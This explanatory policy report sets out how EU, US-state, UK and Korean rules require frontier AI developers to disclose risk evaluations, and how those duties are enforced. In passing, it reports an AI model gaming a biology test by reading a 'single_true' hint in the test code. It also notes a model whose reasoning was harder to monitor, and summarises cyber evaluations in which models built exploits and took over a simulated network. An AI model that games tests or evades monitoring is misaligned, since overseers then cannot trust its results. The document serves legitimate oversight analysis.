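# Disclosure of Frontier AI Risk Evaluations to Governments: The Legal Duties and Their Enforcement

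## What a frontier risk evaluation is and how it can reach a government

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Their developers test them for the ability to do severe harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems, or escaping the control of the people who run them. A risk evaluation is a test or analysis of this kind, including its method and results. Developers run most of the tests and hold most of the results, and a growing number of laws require them to share some of those results.

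The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its category for the most capable models, to evaluate them. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice also send a Model Report on each model to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI supervisor. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a report on each new model, and the largest developers must also send confidential risk summaries to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law are similar. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, summarises the approach of these state laws as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The US Congress has passed nothing comparable, although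 *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills in early December 2026. The United Kingdom relies on its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models developers choose to give it. China requires providers of many public AI services to file a security assessment with the internet regulator. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers of the largest models to report on their risk management to the science ministry. The laws cover different sets of models, often defined by the amount of computation used in training.

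### One evaluation, from question to decision

OpenAI's cybersecurity tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, show what an evaluation contains. The tests were based on the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build working "zero-day" exploits, which attack flaws still unknown to the software's makers, in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a high-level goal.

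An evaluation's result depends on which version of the model the testers use and which safeguards they leave on. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block dangerous exchanges. A test with all of these safeguards in place measures the product that customers get, while a test with some of them removed comes closer to measuring what someone could do after stealing the model or getting around its safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) specifies that the benchmark results the company published two days before release came from a configuration with "Daybreak Blue" access, which is intended for defensive security work, rather than from the default configuration.

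An evaluation's result also depends on how much effort testers put into drawing out what the model can do, which specialists call elicitation. A reassuring result means little if the testers did not try hard. In the tests that its own security experts supervised, OpenAI ran Astra at the "Ultra" reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents. The experts monitored safety and validated the findings, but could not offer the model ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that this browser build lacked some of the commercial version's protections, so they had the model attack the official release, and it succeeded after a further 12 hours. On a hardened operating system, it took less than 12 hours to raise an ordinary user's access rights.

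Some results were less conclusive. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, but OpenAI suspects that some of them were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed with the flaw it had been assigned, then recalled a different one and succeeded with that. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, against 34 for the previous model. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular used different targets from OpenAI and gave the model no access to the public internet, so its findings do not contradict OpenAI's. They do affect how much confidence the label "Critical" deserves, and an official who received only that label would not know to ask about them.

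Based on the evaluation, OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, delayed parts of its development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

### Four levels of detail

Information about an evaluation can leave a company at four levels of detail: the raw test records, the full report, a summary, or a bare statement that testing took place. The most important feature of any disclosure rule is which of these a government gets.

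Raw records are the transcripts of what the model did, the logs, and the score for each attempt. They reveal faults that a table of percentages would not show. In a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, the model had to say which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, and the testers withheld the fact that exactly one would. The transcripts showed that some interim versions of the model had worked this out from a name in the test's software that contained "single_true".

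A full report sets out method, results and reasoning, so that a competent reader can judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. OpenAI wrote one on Astra's protections, an internal Safeguards Report that informed the leadership's decision to release Astra. OpenAI describes the system card's account of those protections as a public summary of that report, without the details that could help an attacker. The card gives more detail on the cyber tests, including methods and scores, but leaves out the names of the products that Astra broke into. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is less detailed than the card and covers the cyber finding in a few sentences.

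OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) came close to the barest level. It reported that, after recent internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The warning was useful and came nearly four weeks before the system card, but an official can do very little with such a statement except ask for more information.

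### Seven routes to a government

| Route | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled filing | The developer sends a document at a time that the rules fix | The EU's Model Report |
| Publication | The developer publishes, and officials read what everyone else reads | The report on each new model under SB 53 |
| Incident report | The developer notifies an authority after something has gone wrong | Incident reports to Cal OES |
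| Answer to a formal demand | An authority uses a legal power to ask for documents or answers | A request for information from the European Commission |
| Direct testing | A state body runs its own tests on the model | The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests |
| Outside audit | An independent examiner tests the model or checks the developer's tests | The external auditors that the White House wants developers to hire by 31 December 2026 |
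| Voluntary sharing | The developer hands over results without a legal duty | Sharing with the US Commerce Department's testing centre |

The route by which an evaluation reaches a government strongly affects how much detail the government gets. Published evaluations tend to be summaries, because attackers can read them too. A government gets much more detail by testing a model itself, since it chooses the question and produces the records. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a test of a model from the developer Anthropic on a simulated company network, where a complete takeover requires 32 steps and, by the Institute's estimate, 20 hours of human work. The model completed the takeover in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Its performance was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the units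 of text that a model reads and writes), so these results probably understate what it could do on this network. However, the network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the Institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. The Institute knew these limits because it ran the test, whereas an agency that reads a company's filing knows them only if the company has written them down.

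Direct testing requires access to the model and people who can use it, and governments differ widely in how much they have of both. The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

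### The case for compulsory disclosure, and the case against

The argument for requiring disclosure starts from the fact that developers hold the evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest statement of this argument in American policy. Governor Gavin Newsom of California called for the expert group that wrote it in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill. The group endorsed no particular law but proposed the principle of "trust but verify", under which policy should draw on what developers know, because they understand their technology best, and someone independent should be able to confirm what they claim.

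Much of the support for this is historical. Tobacco companies had confirmed the harm of smoking in their own research while they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to ascribe the same motives to AI companies. They are right, because those companies do publish unwelcome findings. OpenAI, for instance, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. But AI companies are in the same position as the tobacco and oil companies were, because they sell the product, hold the best evidence of its dangers and decide how much of that evidence to release. AI developers released rather little in 2024. An index of 14 major developers that Bommasani and colleagues cite gave them an average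 of 47 per cent for openness about risks and 31 per cent for openness about the measures against those risks.

A government can use the information when it buys AI systems, writes policy and decides where to spend a small enforcement budget. Even so, the California group often prefers publication to private filing, reasoning that journalists, academics and civil society tend to notice harm first. It accepts disclosure to only an agency or a certified auditor when the material is too sensitive to publish.

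Opponents of compulsory disclosure worry first about trade secrets and the security of the information. Bommasani and colleagues answer that a developer loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and that it can give commercially sensitive material to the government at little risk, assuming the government keeps it secure. That assumption matters a great deal, because a file on unrepaired flaws in a popular browser would be well worth stealing, and the group's own chapter on the internet describes hacks that exposed millions of security clearances. The receiving agency therefore needs better defences when the law requires more detailed disclosures.

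The reply to the concern about burden is that companies already produce much of this material for themselves. Astra's Safeguards Report is an example. The heavier burden may come from several governments wanting the same facts in different forms, so the group advises California to align its rules with those elsewhere. The group also states a firm belief, which it does not measure, that the industry is so immature that openness could increase with minimal harm to any of these other interests.

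In the United States, a duty to disclose also raises a free speech problem because it compels a company to speak. Courts are more likely to uphold such a duty when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the duty is not unduly burdensome. A score of 86 out of 226 seems likely to pass that test, but the judgement that a model is Critical, which officials need most, may be less likely to pass.

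The strongest objection is that rules may be premature. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a multi-author report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes an evidence dilemma in which a government that acts early may entrench ineffective policies, while one that waits may leave society exposed. The Astra tests illustrate the first risk. OpenAI dropped two cyber tests that it had used to identify the next level down, because models had become too good at them for the scores to mean anything. A statute that named those tests would already be out of date. AEI concludes that mandated transparency is the right starting point when technology changes faster than prescriptive rules. The objection therefore applies mostly to laws that dictate the tests, and much less to laws that require developers to disclose whatever tests they ran. The drawback of such disclosure laws is that if each company picks its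 own tests, officials will struggle to compare results across companies.

### Enforcement in four steps

Enforcement has four steps. An authority receives the information. Someone competent then checks it against other evidence or the model itself. If the document falls short, the authority uses a legal power to demand more. Finally, it sanctions the developer with a fine, a lawsuit or a restriction on the model. Each step produces a record that an outsider could in principle see: the filing date, the findings of the check, the demand letter, and the sanction decision or court record. However, the authority may keep the first three confidential.

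An authority can manage one step without the next, and the gap between receiving information and checking it is the easiest to overlook. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), concedes that SB 53 binds companies to their own commitments but objects that it offers no systematic way to verify that they keep them, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. ARI was arguing against the law as a national model and had reason to stress its weaknesses. Ziosi reads the law more favourably, as empowering public bodies to verify what companies claim. They can both be right, because public bodies can have the power to check claims without doing so routinely, and Ziosi too concludes that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation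 and assessment. The state seems to agree that SB 53 is not enough. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reported that it published recommendations for further legislation on 18 November 2026, including safety standards and continuing oversight of developers.

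## Which developers and models the duties cover

Most of these laws cover developers and models based on training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. China's filing rules for public AI services are the exception and set no compute threshold.

| Law | Compute line | What else decides coverage | In force since |
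|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP | The Commission can add a model by decision, and a provider can argue for an exception | 2 August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | Fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Above 10^26 operations | Fuller duties above $500 million in annual revenue | From 1 January 2027 |
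| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | A presidential decree sets the figure | 22 January 2026 |

### The EU test

The AI Act's evaluation duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That definition is hard to apply to a model still in training, so the Act also presumes that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*, text current to 27 July 2026).

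The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the test or after it becomes known that it will. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), companies should estimate the total computing for a large training run before it starts, since they plan it in advance, and notify then if the estimate is above the threshold. The Commission can therefore learn of a model before there is anything to evaluate. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method.

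A provider can contest the presumption by arguing in its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it has to supply the evidence. Its best argument is usually that the model is not among the most advanced, which it can support with benchmark results, or with forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The Commission treats "most advanced" as a moving standard, so the argument for a model slightly above 10^25 FLOP should get stronger each year as the leading models improve. Safeguards do not help the argument, because the Commission regards them as managing a risk that still exists. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case and end only when it tells the provider that it accepts the arguments.

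The Commission can also designate a model by decision, on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria listed in a set of answers from the Commission include the model's evaluated capabilities, its number of users and its access to tools. The Commission can therefore designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it turns out to be as capable or as influential as the leading models. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If the Commission designates a model because its provider failed to notify, the duties apply from the moment the model met the test, and the provider may face a fine.

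### The American and South Korean tests

California sets a higher compute threshold and has no procedure for contesting it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data for general use) that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory in a rich corporate group can qualify.

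The first version of New York's RAISE Act combined the 10^26 threshold with training costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendment replaced this test with California's revenue threshold for large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and the definitions in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* now match California's. The change helps companies that spend heavily on training before they earn much. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state.

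Illinois's SB 315 imposes similar duties, but its thresholds may differ from California's, so a developer near California's thresholds would have to check the Illinois definitions separately. South Korea's Act leaves its compute threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP.

### Estimating a model's training compute

A common estimate multiplies three numbers:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

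Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token, a forward pass predicts what comes next, using about two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition). A backward pass then calculates how to adjust the parameters, using about four more, for a total of about six. The European Commission's guidelines give the formula for "dense" models, in which every parameter is active for every token. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, only the active parameters should be counted.

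Take an invented Model A, with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

Model A exceeds the EU's compute threshold but reaches only about a quarter of California's. If it had 1 trillion total parameters and its developer mistakenly used that figure, the compute estimate would be 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the developer would wrongly conclude that SB 53 applied.

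An invented Model B has 1 trillion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (3 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP

Model B is above both lines.

A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that peak achieved. Ten thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 per cent of peak for 70 days, would perform about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, the same as Model A's training. The Commission accepts either method and allows an error of 30 per cent. An error of that size would not move either invented model across a threshold.

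The formula covers ordinary training, but the legal total can include more. The Commission generally counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission does not count safety evaluations, failed experiments or, when a smaller model is trained on a larger model's outputs (distillation), the training of the larger model. SB 53 lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but in less detail. A developer near 10^26 could therefore get different totals under the two laws.

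### What the developer of Model B owes if it earns $100 million

The EU's duties do not depend on a developer's revenue. The developer of Model B must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and document the results.

In California, the company is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The transparency report can consist of basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and does not have to mention a risk evaluation. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report and send confidential summaries to Cal OES. The civil penalty clause also covers only large frontier developers, so the state cannot use it against this company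 even for the duties it does have.

California would thus learn almost nothing about Model B's dangers unless something went wrong, even though Model B could be just as capable as a richer company's model. If the company's revenue passed $500 million in a calendar year, the fuller duties would begin the following year. The California Legislature wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", though it acknowledged in its findings that such companies may need further legislation. That reasoning fits the developer of Model B less well, because the company is small but not behind the frontier. By contrast, the developer of Model A would have no duties under SB 53 for that model, even if it earned billions.

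### Later training and modified versions

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards a model's total compute in the EU, California and New York, so a model can cross a compute threshold after its main training run, or after release. Model A would need another 7.6 × 10^25 operations to reach California's threshold, more than three times its original training. A model that finished its main run at 9 × 10^25 would need only another 10^25. For this reason, the Commission expects providers below the EU's threshold to keep monitoring their compute.

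The EU and California treat updated versions of a model differently. In the EU, everything a provider builds on one large pre-training run counts as the same model, and the provider must keep assessing its risks. In California, a "substantially modified version" needs a new transparency report. A large developer's own framework must describe how the company decides whether a modification is substantial enough, which gives the developer considerable control over when it has to report again.

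Under the Commission's indicative test, a different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Model A, that is 8 × 10^24 FLOP. A modifier that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it should use a third of 10^25 FLOP instead. If the original was a model with systemic risk, the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the corresponding duties. The Commission expects few modifications to reach this level at present. Under SB 53, whether a company is a frontier developer depends on how much compute it has itself used or intends to use, so a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model does not appear to become one.

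### Open-weight, internal and foreign models

Some developers release a model's weights, its trained parameters, for anyone to download. The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the models pose systemic risk. An open-weight Model A would therefore need the same risk evaluation as a closed one. SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, and its definition of deployment includes letting third parties copy or modify a model.

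The laws differ most on models that a developer uses only internally. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. The European Commission narrows this gap in its guidelines by treating internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the Union. A model that a company used internally to screen job applicants in Paris would probably count as placed on the market, but one that a laboratory used only to speed up its own research, and never intended to release, probably would not. If the laboratory did intend to release it, the duty to notify could arise before training began.

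A difficult case between these two is a company that uses an unreleased model to write much of the code for a commercial product. Whether that use is "essential" for the product is debatable. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer. This uncertainty matters because a laboratory's most capable model may be unreleased.

SB 53 defines a frontier model by its training, so a model can qualify whether or not the developer releases it. Large developers must send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the public transparency report is due only at deployment, and giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment.

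Developers based outside the EU fall under the AI Act if they place a model on the EU market, and they must appoint a representative in the EU. A developer can avoid the duties by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the provider. SB 53's definitions do not depend on where a developer is based, and its revenue test is not limited to money earned in California.

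### EU models from before August 2025

Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission applies this transition to the model's entire lifecycle, including later versions that the provider builds on the same pre-training run. A company could therefore keep improving an older model without losing the extra time, while a competitor that started a new pre-training run would have to comply immediately.

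Models still in training on 2 August 2025 got no such extension. The Commission expected their providers to notify it within two weeks of that date. The duty to notify was in force for a year before the Commission gained the power to impose fines (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*).

### Whether compute is the right measure

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and the Commission itself calls it an imperfect proxy. Better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less compute, so a dangerous model can fall below a fixed threshold. Distillation can have the same effect, because a small model can learn from a much larger one whose training compute does not count toward the small model's total. A fixed threshold can also cover too many models, since cheaper computing lets more developers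 cross it after the frontier has moved on. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, drafters of the Code of Practice's safety chapter said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties. They warned that the 10^25 threshold, which covered a handful of models when the Act passed, might soon stop serving its purpose.

The main argument for compute is that a developer can estimate it before training and measure it before release. A capability test can't be run until there is a model, and the Astra evaluations showed how much the result depends on safeguards and the testers' effort. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise policymakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as the number. Compute seems good enough for deciding who must file, but being below the threshold is weak evidence that a model is safe.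 The EU's approach is better here, because the Commission can add a model that is wrongly left out by the threshold and release one that is wrongly included. Under SB 53, the legislature would have to change the law to do either.

The EU's compute threshold was still 10^25 operations in the text of 27 July 2026, which includes that year's Digital Omnibus amendments. The Commission must change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. Recital 111 of the Act, in the copy published by Mishcon de Reya, also calls for capability benchmarks to supplement it. New York's amendment changed the test for large developers but kept the threshold of 10^26 operations.

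California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. A threshold based on training compute lets developers tell in advance, but it is harder for outsiders to verify because many developers keep their parameter and token counts secret.

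## The evaluation file that EU providers prepare for the AI Office

The AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to produce evidence about that model and keep it ready, but it does much less to make the provider send that evidence to the AI Office. The AI Office receives evaluation results on a schedule mainly because most of the leading developers have signed the Code of Practice.

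### What the Act requires without the Code

*Article 55*, the Future of Life Institute's copy of the EU AI Act's main provision on general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, lists four duties. Providers must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also track, document and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

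The European Commission's *Article 53*, in the text of 27 July 2026, requires a provider to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must include the training and testing process and the results of the model's evaluation. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which the Commission can amend as the technology develops. The provider prepares the documentation "for the purpose of providing it, upon request" to the AI Office and national authorities, which must then respect the Act's confidentiality rules. According to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's summary of the Commission's guidelines, providers need not retrain models from before August 2025 where that is not feasible, but they must disclose and justify any information missing from the documentation.

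The words "upon request" suggest that the Act alone does not generally oblige a company to submit its evaluation results unasked. A provider must act first in a few cases. Article 52, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, requires a notification, but this involves benchmark results only if the provider contests the presumption of systemic risk. The provider must also publish a summary of its training content, which is unrelated to dangerous capabilities. A serious incident report may well include evaluation results, but it is due only after something has gone wrong.

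A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard (a European technical standard written at the Commission's request) must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". This seems to mean that the provider must be able to make its case when the Commission asks. It could also be read as a duty to come forward unasked, since it is difficult to see how a provider could demonstrate compliance with a duty to evaluate without showing the evaluations. But neither Article 53 nor Article 55 sets a date, format or trigger for the demonstration, and Article 53 makes the documents needed for it available on request.

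A company could probably release a model, notify the European Commission of its existence, and keep every test result in its own files until someone asked for them. In its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission says it expects providers to collaborate informally with the AI Office's technical staff, but this expectation has no deadline.

### What signing the Code changes

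The Code fills this gap for the companies that sign it. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for providers to show that they comply (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Its Safety and Security chapter covers the Article 55 duties and is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models.

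Adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, according to the Code's own objectives in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A company that followed a harmonised standard, by contrast, would be legally presumed to conform on the points the standard covered. The main benefit of signing the Code is knowing in advance what officials will look for, since the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to it, as Orrick notes.

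Breaking a commitment in the Code has only indirect legal consequences. Articles 53 and 55 of the Act do not mention a Model Report. If a signatory never filed one, the Commission would presumably have to find a breach of the Act itself before it could impose a fine, though the missing report would be an obvious reason to investigate.

### One model from planning to release

Suppose the developer of Model A, the invented model from the compute calculation above, has signed the Code and has never had a model with systemic risk before. It plans a training run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, notifies the Commission on 11 January 2027 and releases the model in the EU on 1 June 2027. The deadlines in the Code's safety and security chapter, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, would then be as follows.

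| Date | Step | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The developer notifies the Commission | A duty under the Act itself |
| 8 February 2027 | It approves its safety framework | Within four weeks of notification, and at least two weeks before release |
| 15 February 2027 | It gives the AI Office the unredacted framework | Within five business days of approval |
| February to May 2027 | It runs lighter tests during training, then a full risk assessment | The full assessment must come before release |
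| 1 June 2027 | It releases the model and gives the AI Office the Model Report | By the time of release |
| 22 June 2027 | Last day for the Model Report if the developer uses the permitted delay | Up to 15 business days |
| 1 December 2027 | It provides an updated Model Report | At least every six months for its most capable models |
| 1 June 2028 | It reviews the framework | Every 12 months from release, or sooner if there is reason to |
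| 1 June 2037 | It may discard the supporting documentation | At least 10 years after release |

The AI Office receives the safety framework first, in this case before there is a trained model to test, so the framework contains plans and criteria rather than findings. The developer states when during training it will run lighter tests, which risk tiers it uses, what safeguards it will need at each tier, and who in the company is responsible for what. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. That forecast may be the most useful part for officials, because it gives them notice of risks that tests cannot yet detect.

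The second deadline for the framework, two weeks before release, matters when a model crosses the compute threshold late. If extra training pushed a model over the threshold and the developer notified the Commission on 18 May, the four-week deadline would fall on 15 June. But if the developer planned to release the model on 1 June, it would have to approve its framework by 18 May, the same day as the notification.

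Before release, the developer carries out a full assessment in four steps. It first identifies the systemic risks and develops scenarios for how each could cause harm. It then analyses each risk, using model evaluations and other evidence, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Third, it decides whether the risks are acceptable under the criteria in its framework. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, and it may not release the model until the risks are acceptable. The assessment must cover four risks for every model: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate period for most evaluations, so testing that began in mid-May would look rushed for a release on 1 June.

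The Model Report is due by the time of release, and this timing is the weakest point in the arrangement. The Code requires no waiting period or approval, so the AI Office can receive the report on the same day that customers receive the model. The developer may also delay the report by up to 15 business days if it supplies an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report has to contain only the reasons for accepting the risks and any information about changes in the wider risk landscape, not test results. Officials could therefore have the company's conclusion without the evidence for up to three weeks after release, unless they used their powers under the Act to ask for more.

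The AI Office receives both documents without redactions, except that a signatory may redact its Model Report where the national security laws that apply to it require this. For American developers, this exception could matter most in the fields with the gravest risks, such as nuclear weapons, because some tests there may involve classified material.

### Updates after release

The developer must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. This could be, for example, a new capability, a new use, a serious incident or near miss with this model or a similar one, or a better test method that casts doubt on the earlier results.

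How quickly the developer must update its report depends on what prompts the update. Suppose that in September the developer wants to give Model A access to new tools that would materially change what the model can do. Because the change is deliberate, the developer must complete the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the change to customers. Now suppose that in October an outside researcher finds a way of prompting Model A that greatly improves its performance in cyberattacks. Under the Code, the developer must then update the report within "a reasonable amount of time" and deliver it within five business days of the update being "confirmed". An update is confirmed when it has passed the developer's own approval procedures, so the developer largely decides when the five days begin.

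The six-monthly update limits how long this can go on, but it applies only to a developer's most capable models on the market. The developer can skip it if the model has not changed since the last report, or if a more capable model will replace it at the top of the range in less than a month. The first exception makes sense, though people can learn to do more with a model that has not changed.

### Simplified routes

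Small, medium-sized and slightly larger companies may include less detail in the Model Report, as far as their size and capacity make this necessary. Any signatory can cover several models in one report if it cannot explain them separately. It can also refer to documents the AI Office already has.

The more important shortcut is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. If the developer of Model A builds a cheaper version, it may use this shortcut for a particular risk when three conditions hold. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to occur, the new model must score no higher than Model A on suitable benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk. The Code allows small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. The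 developer then does not need outside evaluators for that risk. If the new model qualifies on every identified risk, the developer is also exempt from the six-monthly update. It must still send the AI Office a Model Report and justify the comparison there.

The comparison depends on how well the earlier model was assessed. Normally that model must have been through the full process, and the AI Office must have its report. But a model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can also serve as the reference without having been assessed under it, provided the developer knows the model well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This loophole is probably shrinking, because a new model that scores no higher than one from mid-2025 is now far behind the frontier. If the reference model later no longer qualifies as safe, the developer has six months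 to find another or to complete the work it skipped.

### What the Model Report contains

On the four-level scale of detail described earlier, the Model Report is a full report with a small sample of raw records attached. Some parts of it would let an official check the company's conclusion much more thoroughly than others.

| Part of the report | What the developer provides | What a regulator can do with it |
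|---|---|---|
| Model description | Architecture and training in outline, versions in use, intended behaviour, system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) | Mostly background, although officials can compare intended behaviour with what the model does |
| Risk modelling | Results of modelling the risk scenarios, assumptions about use, estimates of likelihood and severity | Question the assumptions; a rating such as "moderate" only restates a judgement |
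| Evaluations | All results relevant to the risks, with the tasks, scoring, elicitation and any human baselines | Check whether the results support the conclusion |
| Samples | At least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any others that materially affected the analysis | Check a little of the raw record |
| Safeguards | All safety and security measures, how they meet the Code's requirements, and the limits of the safety measures | Check them where test results are attached; a description alone restates the claim |
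| Reasons for going ahead | The case for accepting the risks, the safety margin, the conditions under which the case would fail, how the company decided | Mostly restates the conclusion, but officials can watch for the conditions |
| Outside input | Available reports from external evaluators and security reviewers, and whether outside views influenced the decision | Compare independent findings with the developer's |
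| Plans | How the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months | Prepare for the next assessment |

The evaluation entries are the core of the file. Besides the scores, the Code calls for an account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities. Testers must match the skill of the people who might misuse the model and give it the tools it will have in real use. They should have suitable access to the version with the fewest safeguards. For a test like OpenAI's on the browser, the report would have to explain the reasoning setting, the web access and the subagents. The report must also compare the risks with safeguards in place against the risks from the model at full capability, which shows how much the company's case depends on its safeguards.

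The samples are valuable but few. Suppose that a fault, such as a clue in the test software that gives the answer away, affects 10 per cent of the transcripts in one evaluation. The chance that five random samples include at least one of them is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41 per cent.

If the fault affects 2 per cent of transcripts, officials have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it in five samples, and would need roughly 150 to have a 95 per cent chance. Five samples are enough to show an official what a test looks like, but far too few to show that it worked. The Code addresses this problem by letting the AI Office ask for a sufficiently large number of further samples.

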